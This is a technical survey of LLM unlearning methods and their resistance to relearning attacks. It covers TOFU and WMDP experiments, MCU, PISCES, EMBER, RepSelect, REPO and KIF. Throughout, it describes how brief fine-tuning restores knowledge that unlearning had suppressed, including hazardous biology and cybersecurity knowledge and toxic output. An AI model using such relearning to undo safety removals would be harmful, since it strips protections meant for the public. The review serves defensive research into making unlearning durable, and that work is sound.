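Chen and colleagues tested FRAG on 30 TOFU models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, produced by five unlearning methods. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Higher scores should go with less recovery, so a good predictor should have a strongly negative correlation. They report −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. One of the five methods, a form of pruning called FRP, selects weights by the same principle as FRAG, which could make FRAG look more accurate than it is. Without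 FRP, they report −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

FRAG's advantage is probably smaller than the paper reports. The paper also lists each model's scores and recovery. For the 15 smaller models, correlations calculated from those lists match the reported values for distance, −0.56 with FRP and −0.36 without. For FRAG, the calculated correlations are only about −0.6 and −0.3, while the paper reports −0.92 and −0.85. Rounding in the lists can't explain that gap.

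A comparison between two pruning methods is better evidence that placement matters. Both moved the 1-billion-parameter model about equally far, by 120 and 123 units, but relearning raised extraction strength by 0.144 after ordinary selective pruning and by only 0.049 after FRP. Even this comparison is not clean, because FRP also damaged the model's general performance more. Both methods moved the model much further than unlearning should require, since the never-taught models of that size were only about 3 units from the originals.

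### Directions that relearning restores slowly

Distance and FRAG describe the weights. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the hidden states to find which changes made by unlearning disappear in relearning. They recorded MLP outputs on the forget set in Llama-3.1-8B and sorted the outputs' principal components by variance. They call the first few components dominant and the thousands of others minor.

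For each component $v_k$, they compared the average states before unlearning ($h_o$), after unlearning ($h_u$) and after relearning ($h_r$):

$$R_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

If unlearning moves the state by 10 along a component and relearning moves it back by 9, $R_k$ is 0.9. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. The minor components changed little and recovered less. The same pattern appeared with GradDiff, NPO and RMU.

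Their theorem connects recovery to the variance $\sigma_k^2$ along each component. After $t$ steps of relearning,

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,t}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose a dominant component recovers 90% in 10 steps. A component with a hundredth of the variance recovers only about 2% in that time, and needs 1,000 steps to reach 90%.

A single linear layer shows where such a law could come from. Let $E$ be the layer's current weight matrix minus its original one. If relearning reduces the squared error in the layer's output, the average gradient is $E\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs. Along a principal component of the inputs with variance $\sigma_k^2$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining difference by $1-\eta\sigma_k^2$. Training therefore corrects the weights faster along directions in which the inputs vary more.

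For a whole transformer, the theorem needs several assumptions. The weight changes must be small enough that hidden states change in proportion to them. An update made for one text must shift the hidden states of other texts by a similar amount, equally in all directions. The relearning data must also have nearly the same dominant components as the forget set, which is reasonable for training on $T$ but less so for training on maths. Xiao and colleagues then show that gradients are larger along dominant components and infer the exponential return from this. That inference is not fully justified, because the size of a gradient doesn't by itself determine how fast training restores the old state. The theorem is best read as an explanation of the measured pattern, for which the measurements are the main evidence.

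The method they built on it, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant part of a hidden state before computing the forget loss:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (h\cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average hidden state, and the others are the $K-1$ most dominant components. Changes along these directions no longer reduce the loss, so training has to produce the forgetting through changes along other directions. MCU can be added to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which changes MLP outputs until they no longer point in their original direction. It can also be combined with CIR, an earlier technique that removes common directions from the gradients before each weight update.

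The table shows accuracy on held-out WMDP questions before and after training on the other WMDP questions, measured as the average probability given to the right letter. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. SAM, an alternative to MCU, steers training towards regions where the loss is flat.

| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
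|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25.1% | 57.0% | 29.0% | 69.0% |
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
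| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |

MCU made little difference by itself. CIR accounted for most of the improvement, and MCU improved on it by a few points. On cybersecurity, SAM improved on CIR by more than MCU did, which fits the earlier suggestion that sharp curvature makes forgetting easier to undo. The held-out sets are small, at about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, so one biology question changes the score by more than three points. GradDiff's 69.0% exceeds the original model's score, which suggests that the training also taught the models something about answering such questions.

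A control experiment supports the role of the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues removed 32 middle or 32 random directions instead of the top 32. Cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was then 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, about the same as with CIR alone. Removing the top 32 gave 31.6%. Leaving the average direction $v_0$ out of the removal made the biology result much worse, at 35.4% instead of 26.4%. Whatever all forget-set texts have in common seems particularly easy to restore.

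### What the explanations predict for GradDiff, NPO and RMU

The TOFU experiments by Chen and colleagues allow a direct comparison. The table shows the rise in extraction strength after relearning. Values are averaged over three forget-set sizes, and FRAG is multiplied by 100.

| Model and method | Distance | FRAG × 100 | Rise, retain set only | Rise, retain and forget sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
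| 1B, GradDiff | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.134 | 0.318 |
| 1B, NPO | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.205 |
| 1B, RMU | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.307 | 0.637 |
| 3B, GradDiff | 0.937 | 0.005 | 0.184 | 0.358 |
| 3B, NPO | 1.506 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.198 |
| 3B, RMU | 1.488 | 0.007 | 0.068 | 0.700 |

Distance predicts that NPO and RMU will resist relearning about equally well and GradDiff will resist it least. This is roughly right for the larger model when relearning uses only the retain set. When relearning also uses the forget set, both models recover far more of what they unlearned with RMU than with either of the other methods.

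FRAG is close to zero for GradDiff, NPO and RMU, which correctly marks all three as fragile. The two pruning methods scored between 0.4 and 3.7. But the tiny differences among the three fragile methods put them in the wrong order, with RMU highest and NPO lowest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates selective changes from diffuse ones much better than it ranks the diffuse ones.

The minor-components account also predicts that all three methods will be fragile, since all three mainly change dominant components. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the unlearned models did return to nearly their original score. The account doesn't explain why RMU does so badly on TOFU. By the theorem's logic, RMU might be expected to resist relearning, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions should lie mostly along minor components. But the theorem assumes small changes, and RMU's shift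 is large. The shift is also nearly the same for every forget-set text, so each relearning example pushes against it in the same direction. That would fit the finding about the average direction $v_0$, and the 2024 result that deleting RMU's added vector restored much of the lost accuracy.

The ranking also depends on the knowledge being tested. On WMDP's biology questions, models recovered less knowledge after RMU than after GradDiff or NPO, but RMU had also damaged the model more, lowering its MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, compared with 56.1% for GradDiff and 51.9% for NPO. For invented birthdays, Deeb and Roger found the same order as on TOFU, with much more recovery after RMU than after GradDiff.

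FRAG and the minor-components account both rest on the premise that relearning can correct only what its training data activate, but they differ over which data matter. FRAG favours weights that are inactive on the retain set. MCU favours directions that vary little even within the forget set, so it should hold up better when the relearning data resemble what was forgotten. Distance does not depend on the data, but it may still partly explain MCU's success. Xiao and colleagues compared models with equal forgetting on the cybersecurity questions. MCU had needed 208 training steps to reach that level and CIR alone had needed 96, so the MCU model may simply have moved further. They did not report its distance or its FRAG.

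## Methods that choose which weights to edit

GradDiff and NPO usually let training change any weight in the network, and the changes are spread thinly. If most of these changes miss the weights that hold the forgotten facts, that could explain why the facts return so easily. Localised methods first try to identify the components that store or retrieve the knowledge, then change only those. Their success depends on how researchers find the components and on whether a fact has a definite location.

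### Looking up a fact and extracting it

Researchers usually find a component by measuring its effect on the model's answer. In causal tracing, they corrupt a prompt so that the model gets the answer wrong, restore the original output of one component at a time, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) call both methods output tracing and argue that they tend to pick the wrong components.

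Their argument builds on an account of recall in which early MLPs add a subject's attributes to the hidden state at its name, and later layers extract the attribute needed to answer the question. Every question about an athlete's sport may use the same few extraction components, so each component has a large effect on the answer. Several early MLPs look up the sport together, so each has a smaller effect. Editing the extraction components could therefore stop the model from answering one form of question but leave "basketball" in the hidden state at the athlete's name, where another form of question could still retrieve it.

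Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers where the attribute first appears. They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict whether each of 1,567 athletes plays basketball, baseball or football. Accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. CounterFact, a collection of facts on many subjects, has too many different answers for such a probe. For these facts, they first found the attention heads and MLPs that directly change the score of the right answer, and then the MLPs that contribute most to the answer through those components.

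They then fine-tuned only the chosen MLPs. In most of the experiments the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

The first term trains the model to give a false answer to each forget-set question, the second preserves other facts, and the third is ordinary training on general text. These experiments replace facts, so they are closer to editing than to unlearning.

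### New question formats, relearning and probes

One experiment used a pure forget loss, which lowered the probability of the right sport for every basketball player. The table shows how often the models still gave the right answer.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, original wording | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
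| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole network | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The clearest case of forgetting that depends on the wording comes from editing the weights chosen by attribution patching. The edited model never gave the right sport in the original format, but it still chose the right sport in 77% of the multiple-choice questions.

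The advantage over training the whole network is less certain. Random guessing among the four sports would be right about 25% of the time. Both 11.0% and 19.6% are below that, so the lower score may only reflect stronger suppression of the word "basketball". Every answer to be forgotten in this experiment was that word, so suppressing it is an easy way to pass.

In a second experiment, the researchers taught the models a wrong sport for 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes. Only edits to the lookup MLPs carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer more often than after any other localisation, by more than 40%. Edits to the lookup MLPs also transferred best on CounterFact.

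Guo and colleagues tested relearning with Deeb and Roger's design, retraining the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing them on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. This is good evidence against causal tracing as a guide, but weaker evidence for the lookup MLPs, because training the whole network, all MLPs or randomly chosen components gave competitive results. The 20% is also hard to interpret. If it is plain accuracy, it is below the one in three expected from guessing among three sports, which suggests that the models were still repeating the false answers they had learned. On CounterFact, no version regained more than 7%, so the test could not show which method was better.

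The researchers also trained probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied the probes to the edited athletes. After output-tracing edits, the probes identified the original sport almost perfectly in some early layers. After edits to the lookup MLPs, the probes identified the original sport least often, and the replacement sport appeared in earlier layers.

Part of this difference comes from where the edits were made. In Gemma-7B, output tracing chose mostly late MLPs, and changing them can't affect earlier hidden states, as in Kaleem's frozen-layer models. The researchers had also used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers, so editing those layers was likely to do well on this test. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole network, all MLPs, or random MLPs again did about as well.

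The evidence that the other methods mainly change extraction components is mixed. To compare where edits fall, the researchers learned which weights to set to zero, about 6 million in each case. With components chosen by causal tracing, this removed 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLPs, 0.13% in the lookup MLPs and 0.11% in the extraction heads. With attribution patching, the extraction heads lost a much larger share than the lookup MLPs, 0.60% compared with 0.12%. The gap was wider when any weight in the network could be removed, at 1.3% compared with 0.10%. In both of these cases, the extraction MLPs lost only a slightly larger share than the lookup MLPs.

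### Editing one concept out of the value vectors

The MLPs that store the target knowledge also store much else. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method, PISCES, edits within individual value vectors, which often mix several concepts. It uses sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of MLP layers. Since an MLP's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, the same autoencoder can split each value vector into features.

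To find the features for a concept, the researchers multiply each feature's direction by the output matrix and look for many of the concept's words among those it raises or lowers most. They check the candidates by hand. Let $m_f^i$ be the strength of feature $f$ in value vector $v_i$, and $\hat m_f$ its greatest strength in any value vector. PISCES changes the feature wherever it is strong enough:

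$$\text{if } m_f^i \ge \tau\,\hat m_f, \quad \text{set } m_f^i \text{ to } -\mu\,\hat m_f$$

The decoder then rebuilds the value vector, which replaces the original in the weights. For example, if a Harry Potter feature's greatest strength is 4, with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$, its strength is set to −4 in every vector where it is at least 2. Each rebuilt vector contains a small error, so the threshold $\tau$ limits the number of edits.

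A negative strength does more than delete the concept, because the edited vector then suppresses words such as "Hogwarts". Training that never included the concept would not be expected to produce such a vector. PISCES may therefore make the concept's words less likely than they would be in a model never trained on it, as Kaleem found for other methods.

The researchers erased 11 concepts, including golf, uranium and Harry Potter, and tried 100 settings of every method for each concept. They tested the models on open-ended questions, then trained them on texts about the concept that didn't contain the answers. Scores in the table are percentages of the original model's performance. ELM trains adapters to change the model's output distribution. AlphaEdit is related to MEMIT and is designed to leave other facts unchanged.

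| Model and method | Concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Writing quality | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
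| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 100.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 102.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 103.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |

PISCES forgot about as much as the best alternative on each model, with differences well within the margins of error. On Llama, RMU matched it on almost every measure except resistance to relearning, where RMU trailed by nearly 28 points. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning equally well but halved the quality of the model's writing. (The table comes from the preprint, where the largest advantage in relearning is 38%. The published abstract gives 41%.) Even after PISCES, Llama regained most of what it had lost, so the edits left much of the knowledge in place.

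The results also depend on which features the autoencoder has learned. Among the 11 concepts tested in Gemma, the model's accuracy after erasure was lower on those with better-matching features (correlation −0.72). PISCES worked well for golf and baseball but less well for uranium, which had no clear features. MMLU scores tended to be lower when more features were edited, probably because the errors in the rebuilt vectors add up.

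Under Guo and colleagues' distinction, PISCES is an output-tracing method because it selects features by the words they promote. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this selection is less reliable in early layers, where much of the lookup happens, so PISCES might do badly when the question format changes. Suslik and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PISCES, found that it suppresses written answers but performs poorly on multiple-choice questions, and left it out of their main comparison for that reason. Its low scores on open questions therefore exaggerate how much knowledge it removes.

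### What MLP edits leave in the embeddings

The residual stream starts from a token's embedding, and editing the MLPs does not change that embedding. If the embedding of "Hogwarts" already shares a component with those of "wand" and "Sorting", the concept they share enters the network however the MLPs are edited.

EMBER, the embedding edit that Suslik and colleagues developed, isolates that shared component. It takes the tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones, and approximates their embeddings as sums of 100 directions in Gemma-2-2B or 200 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each direction $z_i$ may contribute to only 1% of the tokens. EMBER keeps a direction if its average contribution is more than twice as large for tokens found only in the concept sentences as for tokens found only in the neutral ones, and if a language model judges that its tokens fit the concept. For each of the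 concept's tokens $t$, it then subtracts those directions from the embedding $e_t$:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta\sum_{i\in F_C} Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

Here $F_C$ is the set of selected directions, $Y_{i,t}$ is the contribution of direction $i$ to token $t$, and $\delta$ is the strength of the edit. The researchers often got better erasure with $\delta$ above 1, which subtracts more than the embedding contained.

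Adding EMBER to existing methods provides the best evidence that MLP edits miss something. The table gives accuracy on four-option questions, averaged over 18 concepts. CRISP fine-tunes a model to suppress the concept's autoencoder features.

| Model and method | After erasure | After erasure, with EMBER | After relearning | After relearning, with EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4% | 29.9% | 56% | 47% |
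| Gemma, CRISP | 32.9% | 29.2% | 55% | 42% |
| Llama, RMU | 22.8% | 22.2% | 70% | 47% |
| Llama, CRISP | 36.9% | 26.9% | 76% | 52% |

For RMU on Llama, the embedding edit barely changed accuracy before relearning, but relearning then restored much less of the lost accuracy. Relearning may have relied on knowledge in the embeddings, or damaged embeddings may make it harder to learn anything, old or new, from text about the concept. Suslik and colleagues report a comparison of EMBER with random noise in the same embeddings, but only for embedding edits alone, without relearning. Repeating that comparison with RMU and relearning would help separate the two explanations.

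On open-ended questions, adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP slightly weakened the forgetting. With CRISP on Gemma, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 10.1% on the concept and from 41.9% to 69.1% on similar subjects. The researchers chose the settings for each combination separately, so the embedding edit may simply have allowed gentler changes to the MLPs.

The side effects were greatest for words that belong mainly to the erased concept. With Harry Potter removed, Gemma still described Prince Harry correctly but asked for context when asked who the main character in Harry Potter is. With Valentine's Day removed, Llama could describe the scent of a rose but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. The loop looks more like local collapse than forgetting. Suslik and colleagues edited only tokens from English text and expect the concept to remain reachable through other languages, which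 would mean the knowledge is still in the network.

### Whether the right weights matter

These methods assume that finding the weights that hold a fact helps with unlearning it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested that assumption on TOFU using three published ways of choosing weights. Each selected 10% of a model's value vectors, and NPO updated only those. For comparison, the researchers also ran NPO on a random 10%.

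A method can look better just because it stopped at a different balance between forgetting and retention. The researchers therefore mixed the original weights $\theta_o$ with the unlearned weights $\theta$ in varying proportions,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta$$

and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At each step they measured how much of the forget set and the retain set the model could still reproduce. The area under the resulting curve, for which higher is better, summarises the trade-off.

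| Value vectors chosen by | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations (how strongly each vector contributes) | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex (gradients on forget and retain sets) | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE (estimated influence on both sets) | 0.525 | 0.517 |

No method beat random selection. WAGLE normally scores individual weights, so the researchers also tested it that way on the Llama model, where it got 0.532 and random selection got 0.536.

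Because the methods might have picked the wrong vectors, the researchers put the facts into known value vectors in the controlled experiment described earlier. Updating those vectors was no better than updating others (every p-value was above 0.3). However, the scores varied by roughly 0.01 to 0.03 between random seeds, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage. It also measured only the balance between forgetting and retention, and did not test relearning.

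Boglioni and colleagues did test whether facts return, and found that fewer email addresses leaked when GradDiff could change only the weights that held them. MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which choose their own targets, did not find those weights, and the models they edited leaked many of the addresses. But the design of *LACUNA* also favours localisation, because it puts the forget set and the retain set into separate weights. An edit restricted to the forget set's weights therefore can't overwrite those assigned to the retained details. Lee, Hwang and colleagues had taught the retain set using every weight, so even the correct vectors could also hold retained facts. This difference could explain why restricting edits to the correct weights improved retention in *LACUNA* but not in Lee, Hwang and colleagues' study.

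The results of Guo and colleagues conflict less with those of Lee, Hwang and colleagues than the papers' conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues compared layers at different depths. Lee, Hwang and colleagues drew both their correct and random vectors from the whole network, so each set included early and late layers. Depth could matter a lot even if the choice of vectors within a layer does not. The studies roughly agree where they overlap, since random MLPs also did well in the relearning test by Guo and colleagues.

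The experiments show that editing late extraction components can leave a fact retrievable through other question formats, and that a model can stop giving an answer without any change to the vectors that store it. The success of PISCES and EMBER doesn't establish that location is the cause, because both also differ from fine-tuning in the direction and strength of their edits. Llama's recovery to 65% after PISCES shows that an edit in the right place doesn't prove the knowledge was removed. A more direct test would combine the known storage vectors of Lee, Hwang and colleagues with Deeb and Roger's relearning split, and keep the loss the same throughout.

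It is still unclear how well facts from ordinary pretraining can be located. When Boglioni and colleagues assigned each group of people only 1% or 2% of the available weights, neither of their models memorised enough of the details to be useful, so they raised the share to 5%. They acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in any small set of weights, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to do this in pretraining. Restoring the removed knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU.

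## Training objectives that target internal representations

Most localised methods still compute their loss from the model's output, as GA and NPO do. A small change to the last few layers can lower such a loss, even if every earlier layer still encodes the fact. One remedy is to compute the loss from the hidden state at a chosen layer. Changes to later layers can't reduce that loss, so training has to alter the layers that produce the hidden state. RMU trains the hidden state towards a random vector, and LUNAR trains it towards a state in which the model declines to answer. Another remedy is to keep the output loss but filter its gradient, so that the weights move only in certain directions.

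Four methods from 2026 build on these ideas. RepSelect and REPO change the model's weights directly. KIF trains the model to imitate a filter on its hidden states. SCALPEL applies such a filter only while the model runs, so the weights still contain everything the model has learned.

### Filtering the gradient

RepSelect exploits the form of the gradient for a single weight matrix $W$. Let $a_t$ be the vector that enters the matrix at token $t$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. The gradient for the matrix is a sum of outer products, each of which multiplies every entry of $g_t$ by every entry of $a_t$:

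$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_t g_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

A step of size $\eta$ against this gradient changes the matrix's output for some other input $b$ by

$$\Delta W\, b = -\eta \sum_t g_t\,(a_t\cdot b)$$

Unlearning one text therefore affects another in proportion to the overlap (dot product) between their inputs. Suppose a forget-set token has the input $a_t = (10, 1)$, where the first number measures something common to all English text and the second something specific to virology. A harmless token has the input (10, 0). The forget-set input's overlap is 101 with itself and 100 with the harmless input, so the step changes both outputs almost equally. If the shared part of $a_t$ is first set to zero, leaving (0, 1), the overlaps are 1 and 0. The step must then be much larger to change the forget-set output by the same amount, but it no longer affects the harmless token.

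*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) measured this overlap in Llama-3.2-1B. The gradient for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France was 84% similar to the gradient for a fact about another capital, but only 7 to 10% similar to gradients for facts of a different kind, such as what water contains.

RepSelect begins by training a temporary adapter on the forget set for one pass, to bring out behaviour that the model would not normally show. With the adapter attached, it adds up the gradient of a gradient-ascent loss over the whole forget set. It then factors this total into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength $\lambda_i$, and takes the 512 strongest pairs. If $v_i$ is the input direction of pair $i$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest of the 512 strengths, each input becomes

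$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

A direction ten times as strong as the weakest is scaled to a tenth of its size. RepSelect damps the output gradients in the same way, and the two steps together turn a strength of $\lambda_i$ into $\lambda_{\min}^2/\lambda_i$. With $\lambda_{\min} = 1$, a strength of 10 becomes 0.1, so the strongest of the 512 directions become the weakest. RepSelect then discards the adapter and updates the weights once. This change is permanent, so the method could in principle remove knowledge. The minor-components method of Xiao and colleagues is similar but removes strong directions from the hidden states before computing the loss.

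In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Sondej and colleagues found that the ten strongest directions account for 19.3% of the variance of forget-set inputs and 4.5% of the variance of retain-set inputs, a ratio of 4.3. For the weakest hundred directions they analysed, the ratio is 1.4. The forget set therefore differs most from general text along the directions that RepSelect suppresses, which doesn't quite fit their description of the remaining directions as specific to the forget set.

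A better explanation is that general text hardly uses the weak directions, so changes along them do little harm. The researchers derive the update that lowers performance on the forget set most for a given disturbance to the retain set:

$$\Delta W \propto \Sigma_g^{-1}\,(\nabla_W \mathcal{L})\,\Sigma_a^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_a$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariances of inputs and output gradients on the retain set. If two input directions have equal forget-set gradients but retain-set variances of 4 and 1, the update should move four times as far along the second. A version of RepSelect that approximates this rule did better on three of the five datasets and about equally well on the other two. The researchers now recommend it, although their main results use the version that finds its directions in the forget set.

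### Results under a tight limit on damage

Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once the model's next-word predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted from the original model's by a KL divergence of 0.01, a very tight limit. They then measured the average probability per token of the right answer on 95 biology questions from WMDP. For relearning, they trained the models on facts from other questions, as Deeb and Roger did. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B.

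| Condition | Original | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| After relearning | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| After rounding to 4 bits | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| After training on general biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |

NPO had caused almost no forgetting when it reached the damage limit, so the comparison provides little evidence about how durable its forgetting would be in a model that had forgotten more. RepSelect caused far more forgetting for the same measured damage, and most of it survived relearning, which restored 1.8 of the 14 percentage points removed.

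The researchers also varied the limit from 0.003 to 0.3. With every other method, the answer probability after relearning stayed above 11% at every limit. RepSelect brought it down to 0.5% at the loosest limit, but also lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.3% to 49.4%. The other methods kept the settings chosen for the 0.01 limit, so they might have done better with settings chosen for each limit.

RepSelect was much less successful with abusive answers about animals. It lowered their average token probability in Llama from 15.6% to 12.8%, and relearning then raised it to 17.8%, higher than before unlearning. Some of that rise is new learning, because the same training would also have made the original model more abusive, but RepSelect was still far from removing the abusive answers.

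The low probabilities on the biology questions might be too low, since a model that had never read about virology would still predict some of the common words in an answer. WMDP has no model trained without that material, so there is no baseline for what the probabilities should be.

### Training against an adversary

REPO works on hidden states directly. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, used it to make models less toxic. Their training data pair each prompt with one toxic and one acceptable continuation. A small network, the discriminator, receives the hidden state of each token after the last transformer layer and estimates the probability $q$ that it came from the toxic version. With $d = 1$ for toxic text and $d = 0$ for acceptable text, the discriminator's loss is

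$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[d\log q + (1-d)\log(1-q)\big]$$

The discriminator learns to lower this loss, while the language model learns to raise it by minimising

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The retain term keeps predictions on acceptable text close to the original model's. The discriminator uses hidden states to classify text as toxic or acceptable. If it always assigns 90% to the correct label, its loss is 0.105. If toxic and acceptable text produce identical hidden states, it can do no better than assign 50% to each label, and its loss rises to 0.693. Identical states after the last layer also give identical next-word probabilities, so the model could no longer continue a toxic text differently from an acceptable one.

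The researchers scored toxicity from 0 to 1 with an automated tool, on prompts outside the training data. They then fine-tuned each model on ten toxic examples.

| Model and method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, original | 0.513 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium, NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 |
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 |
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 0.486 | – |
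| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 |

In GPT-2 Medium, relearning undid 29% of REPO's reduction in toxicity, compared with 52% for NPO and 46% for DPO. REPO also changed the weights more. Its learning rate was five times that of NPO and DPO on GPT-2 Medium, and five times DPO's and ten times NPO's on Gemma-2B. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues note that this fits the link Siddiqui and colleagues reported between larger weight changes and robustness. Comparing REPO with a run of NPO or DPO that moved the weights equally far would show how much of its advantage comes from the adversary.

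REPO changes the weights, so it too could remove what it targets, but one of the paper's tests suggests that it partly suppresses the target instead. The researchers removed the average shift that unlearning had introduced into the hidden states, much as in the 2024 analysis of RMU. Toxicity in GPT-2 Medium then rose from 0.206 to 0.308, a third of the way back to its original level, while toxicity in Gemma-2B hardly changed.

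The discriminator also takes input only from the last layer. Earlier layers could still represent toxic text differently, as long as the difference disappears by the last layer.

### Imitating a filter

The first step in the Knowledge Immunization Framework (KIF) is to look for a direction that represents one person. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) wrote 5,824 prompts about 11 musicians and recorded the models' MLP activations. A musician's "signature" is the average activation on prompts about that person minus the average of a comparison set, scaled to length one. The comparison set is random noise rather than text about other people, so Beyoncé's signature, for example, may include what prompts about musicians have in common as well as what is specific to her.

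A filter then shrinks each hidden state $h$ along the signature $s$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h\cdot s)\,s$$

With $\alpha = -1$, this removes the component along $s$ and leaves every other direction unchanged. The filter switches on gradually as that component becomes unusually large. The weights haven't changed at this stage, so turning off the filter restores the original model.

KIF then trains an adapter to make the effect permanent. Each time the filter is triggered, KIF stores a refusal and the original model's factual answer, and it trains the adapter to prefer the refusal. Other loss terms lower the probability of the factual answer and of the musician's name. So although KIF finds its target in the hidden states, it trains on outputs. The adapter changes only attention matrices, so whatever the MLP weights stored about the musician must still be there, contrary to the paper's claim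 that KIF completely removes the knowledge from the weights.

Mahmood and colleagues define "true erasure" as naming the musician in at most 5% of answers and scoring below 1 on a measure of the name's probability early in the answer. Four of nine models met this standard. Both criteria measure the output, and the training loss directly penalises the name's probability, so low scores are not evidence that the hidden states have lost any information.

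The paper's comparison of loss terms doesn't help either. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.33% and 0.275 without the penalty on the name, and 0% and 0.098 without the penalty on factual answers. Both versions meet the stated criteria for true erasure, but the paper classes the first as unstable and the second as merely hiding the knowledge.

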